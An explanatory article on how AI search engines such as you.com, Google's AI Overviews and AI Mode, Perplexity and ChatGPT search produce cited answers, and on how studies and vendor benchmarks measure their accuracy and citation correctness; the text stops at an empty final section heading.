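# Accuracy and citation correctness in AI search engines: you.com, Google and their competitors compared

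## How an AI search engine produces a cited answer

An AI search engine searches the web, writes an answer with a language model, and links to web pages as evidence. A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of pages for the user to read, whereas an AI search engine shows its answer before that list or instead of it. The user can check the answer against the linked pages.

Language models' output needs checking because of how the models work. According to MediaPost's *Google Urges Fact Checking For Anyone Publishing Content Using Generative AI* (2026), Google explained in a post that generative models predict a likely sequence of words from their training data rather than retrieve facts, so their output may contain inaccuracies, known as hallucinations. The term covers both sentences with no basis in fact and sentences with no basis in the sources the model received, although the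 latter may still be true.

Developers try to limit both problems with retrieval, which finds and selects web pages for the model, and grounding, which means basing the answer on those pages instead of on what the model learned in training. In its guide for website owners, Google treats "grounding" as another name for retrieval-augmented generation, the term most research papers use.

Many people now read these answers. Common Sense Media's 2026 safety assessment, *Google Search*, reports that Google receives an estimated 14 billion queries a day and that 75% of American teens and tweens use the AI answers in search results.

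### The products

- you.com opened as a search engine in November 2021 and added YouChat, a chatbot that cites live web results, in December 2022.
- Perplexity launched its answer engine in December 2022.
- Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023 and renamed it Copilot that November.
- Google placed AI Overviews, summaries written by AI, above its ordinary US search results in May 2024. Within weeks Google (2024) acknowledged "some odd and erroneous overviews", along with a large number of faked screenshots.
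- OpenAI released ChatGPT search on 31 October 2024.
- Deep research modes, in which the system runs many searches and writes a long cited report, spread from December 2024, when Google added one to its Gemini assistant. OpenAI, Perplexity, you.com and Microsoft have offered their own versions.
- Google launched AI Mode in the US in May 2025, three months after a test release, according to Solis, in *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique*. AI Mode has its own tab and takes follow-up questions.

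AI Mode is still the smaller of Google's two products. It made up 6.8% of searches in October 2026 data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, according to *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026). General assistants such as Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek also search the web and cite pages, and researchers often test them alongside the products above.

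### One question, followed through the system

Take an invented question: "How long is the ferry to Pellow Island, and can I bring my dog?"

A chat assistant may answer without searching the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also tested a model from each company on the same 1,000 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Without a search, an assistant can answer only from its training, which may be out of date. But searching doesn't always improve the answer. When the researchers switched search off for the prompts on which each model had searched, GPT-5.3-chat's factuality score fell from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5, while Claude's rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41.

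If the system searches, the model usually rewrites the user's question into several shorter queries, perhaps "Pellow Island ferry crossing time 2026" and "Pellow Island ferry dogs". Google calls this query fan-out. In its example, a question about a lawn full of weeds becomes searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. ChatGPT can also search in rounds. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT might start with a general query on CCR8 drug development, look at the results, and then search for conference news on one candidate drug, CHS-114.

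Rewriting a question as search queries can slightly change what it asks. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, replayed 651 questions about US home internet through the programming interfaces of OpenAI and Google. The OpenAI model split each question into about four queries and kept 43% of its words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand that the user had not named to 28%. Between two runs of the same question on the same day, the queries overlapped by 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%. Chen and Koudas used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and the consumer version of ChatGPT may behave differently. Still, with this much variation, a study that tests each question once on a product records only one of many possible answers.

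The queries then go to a search index, which returns a ranked list of pages. Google has its own index. ChatGPT sometimes relies on other companies' search engines, and SiliconANGLE (2024) noted at the launch that OpenAI's documentation named Bing as one of them. The choice of index matters because the model can only ground its answer in the pages the index returns. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT received about 43 web addresses per user prompt and DeepSeek about 14. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results in ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared in Claude's.

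The search may return the wrong page, such as one about a ferry to a different Pellow Island or a joke on a forum, or an outdated one, such as the 2022 timetable. Ranking the right page too low does almost as much harm as missing it. The OpenAI model in the replay consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its list but only 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. A user who repeated the search on Google would be unlikely to see the same pages, since 97% of those the model retrieved were absent from Google's top 50 results for the model's own queries.

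The system then chooses which passages to give the model. For AI Overviews, Google provides snippets from the ranked results. The research system in *SAGEO Arena* (2026) splits pages into passages, scores each passage by the words it shares with the query, reorders the best candidates and gives the top ones to the model. Other systems work as agents, where the model receives titles and short previews and picks which pages to open. The ferry company's page may therefore appear in the results even if the one line with the crossing time never reaches the model.

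Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, measured how much is lost at this point. They took questions that two freely downloadable models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, had answered wrongly without searching, and put a page containing the right answer at the top of the first search results. The models often did not open it. When the researchers instead placed the decisive passage directly in the model's input, accuracy was 51.0 percentage points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron than when they placed a passage that did not settle the question. This test used only about 25 questions per model, and neither model is one of the commercial products. However, a separate comparison on 100 questions is consistent with this result. With 20 results per search instead of five, the right documents appeared more often (by 8.6 points), but accuracy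 hardly changed.

The model then writes the answer from a prompt containing the question, the passages and a set of instructions. A typical instruction, reproduced in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), tells the model to use only the search results and to follow every sentence with a citation that fully supports it. Models do not reliably comply. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) lists developers' limited success in confining a model to the documents in its prompt as a known weakness of such products.

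When writing an answer, the model can misread a source. The best-known case, also cited by Venkit and colleagues, is Google's advice to put glue on pizza, which came from a sarcastic post that the system treated as fact. The model can also add information that no page contains. In the home-internet replay, 46% of the OpenAI model's mentions of brands not named in the question were of brands that no cited page named. Amani and colleagues compared each claim in the answers with the retrieved pages and found that roughly 15 to 20% of claims, and sometimes more, had no support in any of them, cited or not. Those claims were also less factual on average. In ChatGPT's answers, they scored 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

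A model's earlier mistake in a conversation can also make its later answers less accurate. Pagadala and colleagues gave Nemotron passages containing the right answer, but preceded them with the model's own earlier wrong answer, stated confidently. Accuracy was 16.1 points lower than with the passages alone.

The last step attaches the links, and systems do this in different ways. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) compares two designs. In one, the model writes the text and citations in a single pass. In the other, the system first picks out evidence sentences, groups them by theme, and then writes the answer group by group, keeping track of the source throughout. Google describes another design in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* (November 2026). The model composes the response from the web results and "then cites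 and links to the pages that support the information", as quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. Google calls this corroboration. A display step then selects which supporting links to show, weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

Misplaced links are the characteristic error at this stage, and they are common. For example, the sentence about the crossing time links to the page about dogs. Amani and colleagues found that only 30 to 46% of claims were supported by the citation directly after them. Some of the other claims were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the answer. A further 14 to 53%, depending on the product and setting, were supported by a page that ChatGPT, Claude or Grok had retrieved but never cited.

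A model can also write a web address that no search returned. About 5% of the addresses that ChatGPT cited in the donated conversations were like this, but Chen and Koudas found none among 22,315. The different settings probably explain much of the gap, since the first figure comes from real conversations with many versions of ChatGPT and the second from a single model in the autumn of 2026. Such an address may well be genuine. Amani and colleagues classed only 1 to 2% of cited addresses as hallucinated.

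### Four questions about the same answer

Outsiders rarely see these steps. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) says that source selection, writing and citation display are often "black-box platform decisions". A tester usually has only the finished answer and its links, and can ask four separate questions about them: whether the answer is true, whether the cited page exists, whether the page supports the statement, and whether the answer came from that page.

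Suppose the ferry to Pellow Island takes 40 minutes. The system answers "The crossing takes 40 minutes" and links to the ferry company's page about dogs, which does not mention the crossing time. The answer is true and the page is real, but the page does not support the answer. Other combinations of these three properties are also possible.

| Answer and link | True? | Page exists? | Page supports it? | Answer came from it? |
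|---|---|---|---|---|
| "40 minutes", linked to the page about dogs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "55 minutes", taken from the 2022 timetable and linked to it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "40 minutes", produced from training, then linked to the current timetable | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "40 minutes", linked to a timetable address that the model made up | Yes | No | No | No |

Researchers have a measure for each column. Answer accuracy is the share of answers that are true, whatever they cite. For existence, researchers distinguish hallucinated URLs, which do not open and have no archived copy and so probably never existed, from stale URLs, which once worked but no longer do. Support has two measures. Citation precision is the share of citations whose page backs the attached statement, and citation recall is the share of statements needing evidence that are fully backed by their own citations.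 Citation faithfulness, the measure for the last column, is about whether the model used the cited page or the system attached it afterwards.

A good result on one measure is weak evidence about the others. The 55-minute answer would pass any test of its citation but mislead the passenger. The answer with the link about dogs would pass a fact-check, but the link wouldn't help a passenger verify it. The answer produced from training is the hardest to catch, because everything a user can look up is correct. The problem would appear only when the timetable changed and the answer stayed the same.

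Checking thousands of statements by hand is expensive, so most studies use an LLM judge, a language model that is given, for example, a statement and the text of a page and decides whether the page supports the statement. These judges also make mistakes. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran about 80,000 such checks in *DeepTRACE*, and on a sample of 100, their judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with human ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

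## What you.com and Google's other rivals have done to prevent fabricated answers

Most safeguards against fabricated answers in AI search engines are based on three ideas: search the web when the user asks a question, compare several sources, and cite them so that the user can check the answer. you.com has promoted all three, first in a public chatbot and later in a search service for other companies.

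### you.com's path from chatbot to search supplier

When you.com launched YouChat in December 2022, it said that citations and real-time data had made the language model more relevant and accurate. It also conceded that "biases and AI pitfalls remain an ongoing issue", as quoted in *New YouChat Chatbot Offers ChatGPT Style Generative AI Search Engine* (2022). In Weights & Biases' *You.com Rolls Out GPTChat style Function Into Search*, the company explained the design by saying that links let users verify what the chatbot wrote and that web results kept it up to date on questions such as who had won the World Cup. After an upgrade in February 2023, YouChat could answer a question about a share price with a live chart (SiliconANGLE, 2023), which is safer than text from a language model for a number that changes by the minute.

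you.com began selling its search to developers in November 2023, through an application programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software send it queries. According to the press release, *You.com Launches API for Web Search and Retrieval Augmented Generation*, the service returned much longer snippets than a conventional search engine, so that the relevant line was more likely to reach the model. The release also called YouChat the first consumer language model with internet access, although Perplexity launched its answer engine in the same month.

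You.com added a research mode that attached a citation to each point. Richard Socher, then chief executive, demonstrated it with a medical question in a January 2024 Tech Brew interview, *How this early LLM researcher is taking on ChatGPT with his own search engine*. Socher said that people would trust the technology only once its accuracy reached the "high-90%" range, and suggested that reducing hallucinations had brought it there, but he did not mention a test.

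The company then turned to business customers. Around the time of you.com's $50 million funding round in September 2024, Socher acknowledged that Google dominated short factual searches and said the opportunity lay in working with companies, according to South China Morning Post's *Nvidia, DuckDuckGo back AI search*. In 2025 you.com launched ARI Enterprise, a deep research product that could read more than 400 web sources and a customer's internal files. VentureBeat reported that ARI showed users its research plan first and let them change it.

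By November 2026 you.com's home page, *Search and inference for AI*, was advertising APIs for search, cited answers and research. The company's chief technology officer, Saahil Jain, expects AI agents to run more searches than people do (Bronsdon, 2026, *Agents Are Overtaking Humans in Search*). In many cases you.com now supplies the pages while a customer's model writes the answer, so its product is no longer directly comparable with Google's.

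### How you.com's safeguards work

You.com's blog post *AI Hallucinations 101* (May 2025) lists safeguards that include real-time fact-checking, "multi-source verification", visible citations, software that works out what the user is asking, and a choice of language models. The post is marketing text and promises accurate information "every time". Nine months later, Anand (2026), a you.com engineer, wrote more cautiously in *AI Hallucination Prevention and How RAG Helps* that no current design eliminates hallucinations, because a system may retrieve the wrong pages or misuse the right ones.

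**Live search** is the safeguard with the clearest technical description. Anand explains that retrieval systems combine search by meaning, so that "staff pay" finds a page about employee compensation, with search by exact words, which matters for names, codes and dates. A search for the Pellow Island ferry needs exact matching to avoid pages about other islands.

Outside evidence supports the general claim that live search improves accuracy. Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) tested four language models on 1,329 questions about events in 2025. With you.com's search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 50.7% to 84.8% accuracy, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 rose from 2.8% to 79.2%. But the rivals' search tools worked almost as well. OpenAI's built-in search brought GPT-5.6 Terra to 81.2%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the difference between you.com's search and Anthropic's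 own was too small to distinguish from zero.

The remaining errors often came from the choice of source. One question required a sum that included the number of service games Carlos Alcaraz lost while winning the 2022 US Open. you.com's standard search returned a passage with that number, 24, and GPT-5.6 Terra gave the right total. OpenAI's search and a wider you.com search, which returned up to four times as many results, both failed to return the number. In those two runs, the model added correctly but used a wrong number.

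**Cross-checking of sources** is less clearly defined. In *AI Hallucinations 101*, "multi-source verification" means sending queries to private data, the internet and language models, then combining the results. Combining sources does not test them against each other, and a language model is not an independent source of facts. *Introducing the You.com Research API* (2026), the launch post for a later product, says that the system spends more time verifying ambiguous, high-stakes claims than clear, well-sourced ones, and that its higher settings cross-reference more thoroughly. The post does not explain how the system recognises an ambiguous claim or handles disagreement between sources.

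Adding sources also helps less than one might expect. Socher told VentureBeat that a search of 400 sources turns up things a person would not find on Google. But when Braintrust raised the limit from five web and five news results to 20 of each, the retrieved text became more repetitive and came from a less varied set of websites. Many outlets republish the same news agency story, so ten pages that agree may all rely on one source. The larger search raised Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy by 3.2 points and DeepSeek V4's by 2.4, but made no measurable difference for the other two models.

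You.com says its **"patent-pending" fact-checking system** searches the internet in real time and cross-references information from several sources. The blog post gives no further detail and no application number. The most likely match is an application that SuSea, the company behind you.com, filed in July 2023. Prosecution Insights' *Systems and Methods for Real-Time Search Based Generative Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the US patent examiner's analysis of that application.

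The application's claims, which define what a patent would protect, set out a sequence of steps:

1. A user asks about something too recent to be in the model's training data.
2. The server turns the question into search queries and searches the web.
3. A language model receives the question and the results, and writes an answer.
4. The model inserts a clickable citation to a page that supports one or more of its sentences.

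None of the claims involves comparing sources or checking a sentence after the model has written it. If what they describe is the fact-checking system, it is ordinary retrieval and grounding that also adds a link.

In December 2025 the examiner rejected all 20 claims as obvious in light of earlier work, including WebGPT, a research system from OpenAI. The patent office calls such a rejection "final", but an applicant can continue, as SuSea did after an earlier final rejection in 2024. The examiner judged whether the method was new enough to patent, not how well it works. SuSea holds a related patent, *Systems and methods for a customized search platform* (McCann, Mandava and colleagues, 2024), but its abstract is about giving users control and transparency in their searches.

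**Inline citations** work differently for you.com's two kinds of customer. A developer who buys only search receives the address, title and extracted text of each result, according to you.com's technical guide, *The Best API for Grounding LLM Responses with Citations*. The developer's own model then links sentences to pages. It has real addresses to cite but can still attach the wrong one. Anand therefore advises developers to build automated checks that each cited page exists and contains relevant information. Anand also says that you.com offers built-in "source verification", but doesn't describe it.

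You.com's Research API writes the cited answer itself. The launch post shows two abridged answers to a question about cities that have cleaned up their air. The answer from the cheaper setting has four citations in its paragraph on London, while the one from the more thorough setting has none for London and includes the claim that "the response aligns with available studies". The full answers may have contained more citations, but the published example is weak evidence of thorough cross-referencing.

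### What Perplexity, Microsoft and OpenAI have described

*DRACO* (2026) is Perplexity's detailed test of its deep research mode. A team at the company wrote it with Jeremy Yang of Harvard Business School, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Deep Research Race Has a New Leaderboard*. Perplexity's mode, like its rivals', divides a request into parts before searching. The best version tested used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 64.6% on citation quality, compared with 56.2% for the same model using Anthropic's own search and code tools. The two systems took in similar amounts of text, about 779,000 and 691,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per task. Perplexity's advantage probably comes from how it searches and instructs the model, but *DRACO* treats each product as a black box and does not isolate the cause.

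When Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, it connected Bing's search index to an OpenAI model through a system called Prometheus. A component named the Bing Orchestrator wrote a series of internal queries based on the conversation and passed the search results to the model, which Microsoft called grounding. Prometheus also placed citations inside the sentences of the answer, but users had to click through and check them themselves, as at you.com.

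OpenAI worked on cited answers before it released ChatGPT. For WebGPT, its researchers gave a version of the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it on human demonstrations and feedback. The model collected passages while browsing and presented them as references. According to the patent examiner's summary in Prosecution Insights, this was meant to let people judge an answer's accuracy without doing their own research. Because WebGPT gathered its references before writing, they showed what the answer was based on better than links added afterwards would. OpenAI reveals less about its current search tool. Braintrust found that the APIs of OpenAI and Anthropic return the search queries and the cited pages, but not the passages that the model read. Testers can check whether a cited page supports a statement, but not whether the model saw the relevant part.

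### The companies' tests of their own products

you.com and Perplexity have both published tests in which their own products came first. The table shows who made the main decisions in each.

| Test | Who chose the questions | Who chose the rivals | Grader | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| you.com's product comparison, February 2024 | you.com, from its users' queries | you.com | Human raters at a contractor | you.com preferred to ChatGPT-4 and Perplexity Pro |
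| FRAMES, 2025 | Researchers from Google, Harvard and Meta | you.com | Not named | ARI 80% correct |
| DeepConsult, 2025 | you.com | you.com | OpenAI's o3-mini | ARI won 76% of comparisons with OpenAI |
| DeepSearchQA, 2026 | Google DeepMind | you.com | Not named | 83.67% in February, 86.61% in July |
| *DRACO*, 2026 | Perplexity, from its users' requests | Perplexity | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | Perplexity 70.5% overall |

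The one real strength of the 2024 comparison was that the raters, employed by the contractor Invisible Technologies, did not know who had commissioned it. They entered 120 queries into eight products and judged the answers on five criteria, including factual accuracy. But the scoring may have favoured you.com. According to *Inside you.com* (2024), the company compared the "optimal" one of its three premium products on each query with a single rival product. If it picked the optimal one after seeing the ratings, you.com had three attempts at each query while each rival had one. The set also included writing and calculation tasks, which reveal little about search, and none of the five criteria covered whether a cited page supported the answer.

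FRAMES (Factuality, Retrieval, And reasoning MEasurement Set) is a more neutral test because outsiders wrote its 824 questions, which require information from several documents. For example, a system might have to find the population of the town where the designer of the Pellow Island ferry was born. It must find the designer, then the birthplace, then the population, and an error at any step makes the answer wrong. *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (2024), which introduced FRAMES, reported an accuracy of 40.8% when a model answered in a single step and 66% when it could retrieve documents in several rounds.

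ARI's score of 80% was therefore well above the original result, though it still got one question in five wrong. The score measures only the accuracy of ARI's answers, not of its citations. The questions had been public since 2024, so a newer model could have learned some of the answers in training. In Braintrust's experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 50.7% without any search, which shows that memory can matter a great deal in such tests.

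you.com had much more control over DeepConsult. It wrote the benchmark, which has 102 business research questions, and compared ARI only with OpenAI's deep research mode. ARI won 76% of 612 comparisons and lost 14%, with the rest tied. The LLM judge was a rival's model, which removes one obvious source of bias, but an LLM judge may still prefer longer or more polished reports. you.com also pointed out that ARI's reports averaged 162 citations, against 45 in OpenAI's, but that count doesn't measure how many of the citations are correct.

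you.com's 2026 results are higher, and again concern answer accuracy. On DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 difficult research tasks, the Research API scored 83.67% in February. It reached 86.61% in July, after you.com gave the system a browser that can open menus and click through to data tables, according to Shaw (2026), in *The You.com Research API Frontier Tier Reaches a New Level*. Both scores belong to the most expensive setting, called frontier. In July it cost $1.20 per request and took more than five minutes, whereas the default setting cost five cents and took less than 30 seconds. Shaw recommends the default for most uses, so the headline score does not describe what most customers receive.

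In February, Anand reported that you.com's search scored 92.46% on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, and by September the company was advertising 95.17%. Anand contrasted the February score with the 38 to 40% that models such as GPT-4o achieve without search. That comparison shows that search helps, but not that you.com searches better than its rivals. *Same LLM, Better Web Search, Better Outcome* compares you.com directly with Claude's built-in search, using only 50 queries of the company's own. Three timed out on Claude's side, leaving 47.

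*DRACO* is the most carefully documented of these tests and the only one with a separate score for citations. Perplexity started with 1,000 user requests from September and October 2025 where the user seemed unhappy with the response. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific, and Perplexity kept 100 as tasks. Experts in fields such as medicine, law and finance then wrote a marking scheme for each task, with about 39 criteria on average. About 45% of the tasks went back for revision because Perplexity's own system scored above 90% on them.

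Some of these choices put Perplexity at a disadvantage by removing tasks that it already handled well. Others may have helped it. The tasks reflect what Perplexity's customers ask for, and Perplexity chose which competitors to test. It ran its own product with a Claude model released in February 2026, while the OpenAI deep research models dated from June 2025. It did not test you.com.

The choice of judge model affected *DRACO* scores more than rankings. Perplexity's best system scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top four systems were the same, in the same order, under all three judges, but fifth place went to either OpenAI's o3 deep research model or the older Claude Opus 4.5, depending on the judge. *DRACO* scores are therefore much more useful for comparing systems under one judge than as an absolute measure of quality.

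Perplexity had the highest citation score, 64.6%, ahead of 51.5% for Google's Gemini deep research mode and 45.8% for OpenAI's o3 version. The score is the weighted share of available points a system earned, after deductions for faults, on about five citation criteria per task. Most of these criteria gave points for citing particular primary sources, such as a company's official filing. A report could lose points by citing a news article that fully supports its statement, so the score is not the percentage of citations that were correct.

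*DeepResearch Bench* (2025), an outside benchmark, came closer to measuring precision. It found that Perplexity's deep research mode had notably higher citation accuracy than Google's and OpenAI's. Google's mode produced far more supported citations, about 111 per report, even though a smaller share of its citations held up. you.com's comparison of 162 citations with 45 gives only the number of citations. The company's published tests do not report what share of its citations hold up, although Venkit and colleagues have measured it independently.

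## What Google has done in AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google started from a different position from you.com and Perplexity because it could add a language model to an existing search engine, with its own index and more than 20 years of work on ranking. It could also decide for each search whether to show an AI answer, since a user who gets no AI Overview still sees ordinary results, while a chat assistant's user expects a reply. Much of Google's work on errors has gone into deciding when not to show an AI answer.

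### How Google builds an AI Overview

Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes how both products are designed. A customised version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, writes each Overview. It works with the systems that rank ordinary search results and with the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. For the Pellow Island question, the ranking systems would find the ferry company's timetable, and the Knowledge Graph might contain the island's location.

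Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* reports that, according to Google, an AI Overview starts as a normal search plus a few fan-out queries. Google's older retrieval and ranking systems find the pages, and a separate AI layer combines the results into a summary.

Google says AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate as other language model products might, because it designed them to show only information that high-quality web results support. Hallucination here means content with no basis in the sources, so an Overview can repeat a false claim from a source without hallucinating.

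Google says in its design document that the links in an AI Overview lead to web content that "supports the information presented in the overview", but it does not say that the link beside a sentence supports that particular sentence. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, interpret the design more strictly, as intended to let users trace every claim to a specific source. The median Overview in their sample cited eight pages. If only the sixth page supports a claim, the Overview satisfies Google's wording, but a reader who opens the link nearest the claim may find no support for it.

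Some links make checking easier because their web addresses end with a text fragment, a few words from the cited page. The browser scrolls to those words and highlights them, so a link to the ferry timetable could open at the line with the crossing time. Xu and colleagues collected these fragments to identify the passage Google meant to cite. However, a fragment shows only that the page contains those words, not that the model used them to write the sentence.

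Google said in 2024 that "top web results" back its Overviews. Xu and colleagues tested this by comparing the websites each Overview cited with those on the first page of results for the same query. On average, 29.8% of the cited sites did not appear there. They concluded that Google selects sources for Overviews by a different mechanism from its ordinary ranking. Fan-out could produce the same pattern even if Google used its ordinary ranking, because a page about dogs on ferries may rank first for "Pellow Island ferry dogs" but miss the first page for the user's original question. Xu and colleagues saw only the results for the original query, so their comparison can't separate the two explanations.

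### How AI Mode splits a question

AI Mode uses fan-out much more heavily. Suppose the user asks, "Can I take my dog to Pellow Island for the day in October and be home by six?" The model would break this into subtopics, such as the autumn timetable, the last return sailing, and the ferry's and the island's rules on dogs. It searches for these at the same time, on the web and in other sources such as the Knowledge Graph and Google's shopping data, then combines the results into one answer. While it writes, it can find further pages to link to. It also keeps the context, so the user could follow up with "What about a cat?"

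Fan-out gives the system more chances to find the right page, but also more chances to combine facts that don't belong together, such as giving the last sailing time from a summer timetable for a trip in October.

Google tried to reduce errors in AI Mode through training as well as retrieval. It used reinforcement learning to reward the model for statements that its inputs supported and that, in Google's words, it "knows are more likely to be accurate". The training also encouraged the model to look up additional facts in sources such as the Knowledge Graph. Google gave no figures in this account, so outsiders cannot tell how much the training helped.

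It is also unclear which search system supplies pages to AI Mode. The trade publication PPC Land points to FastSearch, a Google system known from US antitrust filings, which returns results faster than full Search but at lower quality. Google has not confirmed that AI Mode uses it. If AI Mode does, it benefits less from Google's ranking than the design document suggests.

Google expects AI Overviews and AI Mode to give different answers and links for the same query because they use different models and techniques. An audit of AI Overviews is therefore weak evidence about AI Mode.

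### What went wrong in May 2024

Within days of the US launch, people shared screenshots of absurd Overviews. The best known suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza, and another answered "How many rocks should I eat?" Liz Reid, then head of Search, responded on 30 May 2024 in Google's *AI Overviews*.

Reid wrote that practically nobody had asked Google about eating rocks before the screenshots spread, and that hardly any serious pages discussed it. Google calls this a data void, a topic with little good information on the web. However, a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it on its website. The Overview drew on that article and linked to it, so the cited page supported the answer even though the answer was false.

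The glue advice similarly came from a joke on a discussion forum. Google blamed such errors on misread queries, misread nuances of language on web pages, and a shortage of good information, rather than on hallucination. Google is right that the model did not invent the advice, but the model also failed to recognise the joke, so the error came from both the language model and the system that retrieved the post.

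Google said its tests found Overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, the boxed extracts it had long shown above some results, but it gave no accuracy figure for either. A featured snippet is copied from a single page, whereas an Overview is new text generated from several, which adds a step where errors can enter. Google also found content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries that produced an Overview. That figure covers harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, not ordinary factual errors such as a wrong ferry time.

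Google said that some of the most alarming screenshots of AI Overviews were fake, including ones about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression. Viral examples are a poor guide to the error rate because some may be fake and because people share odd answers and ignore ordinary mistakes.

Google said it had made more than a dozen technical changes, and described several:

- It improved the detection of nonsensical queries, so that they would not trigger an Overview, and limited satire and humour as sources.
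- It limited the use of posts by ordinary users in answers where they could mislead.
- It stopped showing Overviews for some queries where they had not proved helpful.
- It added restrictions on health queries. For hard news, it already aimed to show no Overview.

Most of these changes affect when an Overview appears or which pages it may use. Google said less about improving how accurately the model interprets those pages, although it mentioned algorithm improvements and removals in response to a small number of Overviews that misinterpreted a page.

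Restricting forum posts did not fully solve even the original problem. On 12 June 2024, Fortune (2024) relayed a report in The Verge that Google still recommended glue when asked how much glue to put on a pizza. This time the Overview cited a Business Insider article about the mistake, so a filter against forums would not have caught it. An article that debunks a claim usually has to repeat it, and a model that misses the context can present the claim as advice.

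### What Google has changed since

By March 2025 Google had turned several of these fixes into general rules. It described measures to keep Overviews off searches in data voids and to stop misleading or satirical content from appearing, and spam filters made specifically for Overviews. It also reported "major gains" in factuality and freshness, again without numbers.

Google classes health as a "Your Money or Your Life" topic, one where bad information can do serious harm. For these queries, Google says it requires stronger support from reliable sources, and many of the resulting Overviews include advice to consult an expert or verify the information. As Xu and colleagues point out, Google doesn't publish the criteria or thresholds it uses to decide when to withhold an Overview, so a user who sees none cannot tell whether Google judged the topic too risky or the summary unnecessary.

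Google has also changed how it displays sources. According to PPC Land, links inside the text of Overviews became widely available in October 2024. A link next to a statement makes it easier to check than a separate list of sources does, if the link is correct. In May 2026 Google added two existing features to AI Overviews and AI Mode. Preferred Sources lets users choose publications they want to see more often, and Highly Cited labels reports that other publications often refer to. Both may help readers choose which sources to trust, but neither shows whether a source supports the sentence it is cited for.

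Since July 2026, website owners have been able to remove a whole site from Google's AI answers through a setting in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. Before that, they had to use controls that also affected their ordinary search listings. Google introduced the setting under pressure from the UK competition regulator. Controls for individual pages are due in March 2027. If many reliable publishers opt out, Google will have fewer good pages to base its answers on.

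The models have changed more often than anything else. The table lists the main changes that Google or the trade press has dated.

| Date | Product | Model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AI Mode (test version) | Custom version of Gemini 2.0 |
| May 2025 | AI Mode | Gemini 2.5 |
| November 2025 | AI Mode | Gemini 3 Pro, as an option |
| 27 January 2026 | AI Overviews | Gemini 3, as the default worldwide |
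| 12 November 2026 | AI Mode | Gemini 4 Hydrogen, as the default for all users |
| 12 November 2026 | AI Overviews | Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for the hardest questions |
| 3 December 2026 | AI Mode | Gemini 4 Neon, for paying subscribers |

Google announced the January change in *Just ask anything*, and PPC Land (2026) gives its date. In November, Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default model in AI Mode, according to Southern (2026), who distinguishes between AI Mode and AI Overviews. Most recently, Google added Gemini 4 Neon to AI Mode for subscribers (Schwartz, 2026).

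In early December 2026, Gemini 4 Hydrogen runs AI Mode by default, and subscribers to Google's Pro and Ultra plans can use Gemini 4 Neon. It is less clear which model writes AI Overviews. Hydrogen writes them for the hardest questions, but Gemini 3 appears to be the last model that Google announced as the general default, and Google may have replaced it since for easier questions. *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026) describes bringing Hydrogen to Search globally, which could give the impression that Hydrogen now writes every answer.

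Google automatically sends different questions to different models. When it introduced Gemini 3 to Search, Google said it would route the most challenging questions in AI Overviews and AI Mode to that model, and that Gemini 3 would run more searches per question. Robby Stein, who runs product for Google Search, makes a similar claim about Hydrogen in Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026), saying that the model's reasoning improves fan-out and leads users to a broader range of links. A model upgrade can therefore change both which pages the system finds and how it writes about them.

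Each upgrade may improve the accuracy of the model and of the answers in Search by different amounts. Google says Hydrogen makes less than a fifth as many invented statements as its predecessor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Lazovsky's Russian news article *Google выпустила Gemini 4 Hydrogen*. That figure describes the model, not AI Overviews or AI Mode. In Search, the model works from retrieved pages, and even a better model can receive an outdated timetable. Hydrogen's effect is also hard to measure from outside, because Google made the switch two days into a core update, a broad change to its ranking systems, and a before-and-after test would pick up both changes.

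### When AI Overviews appear

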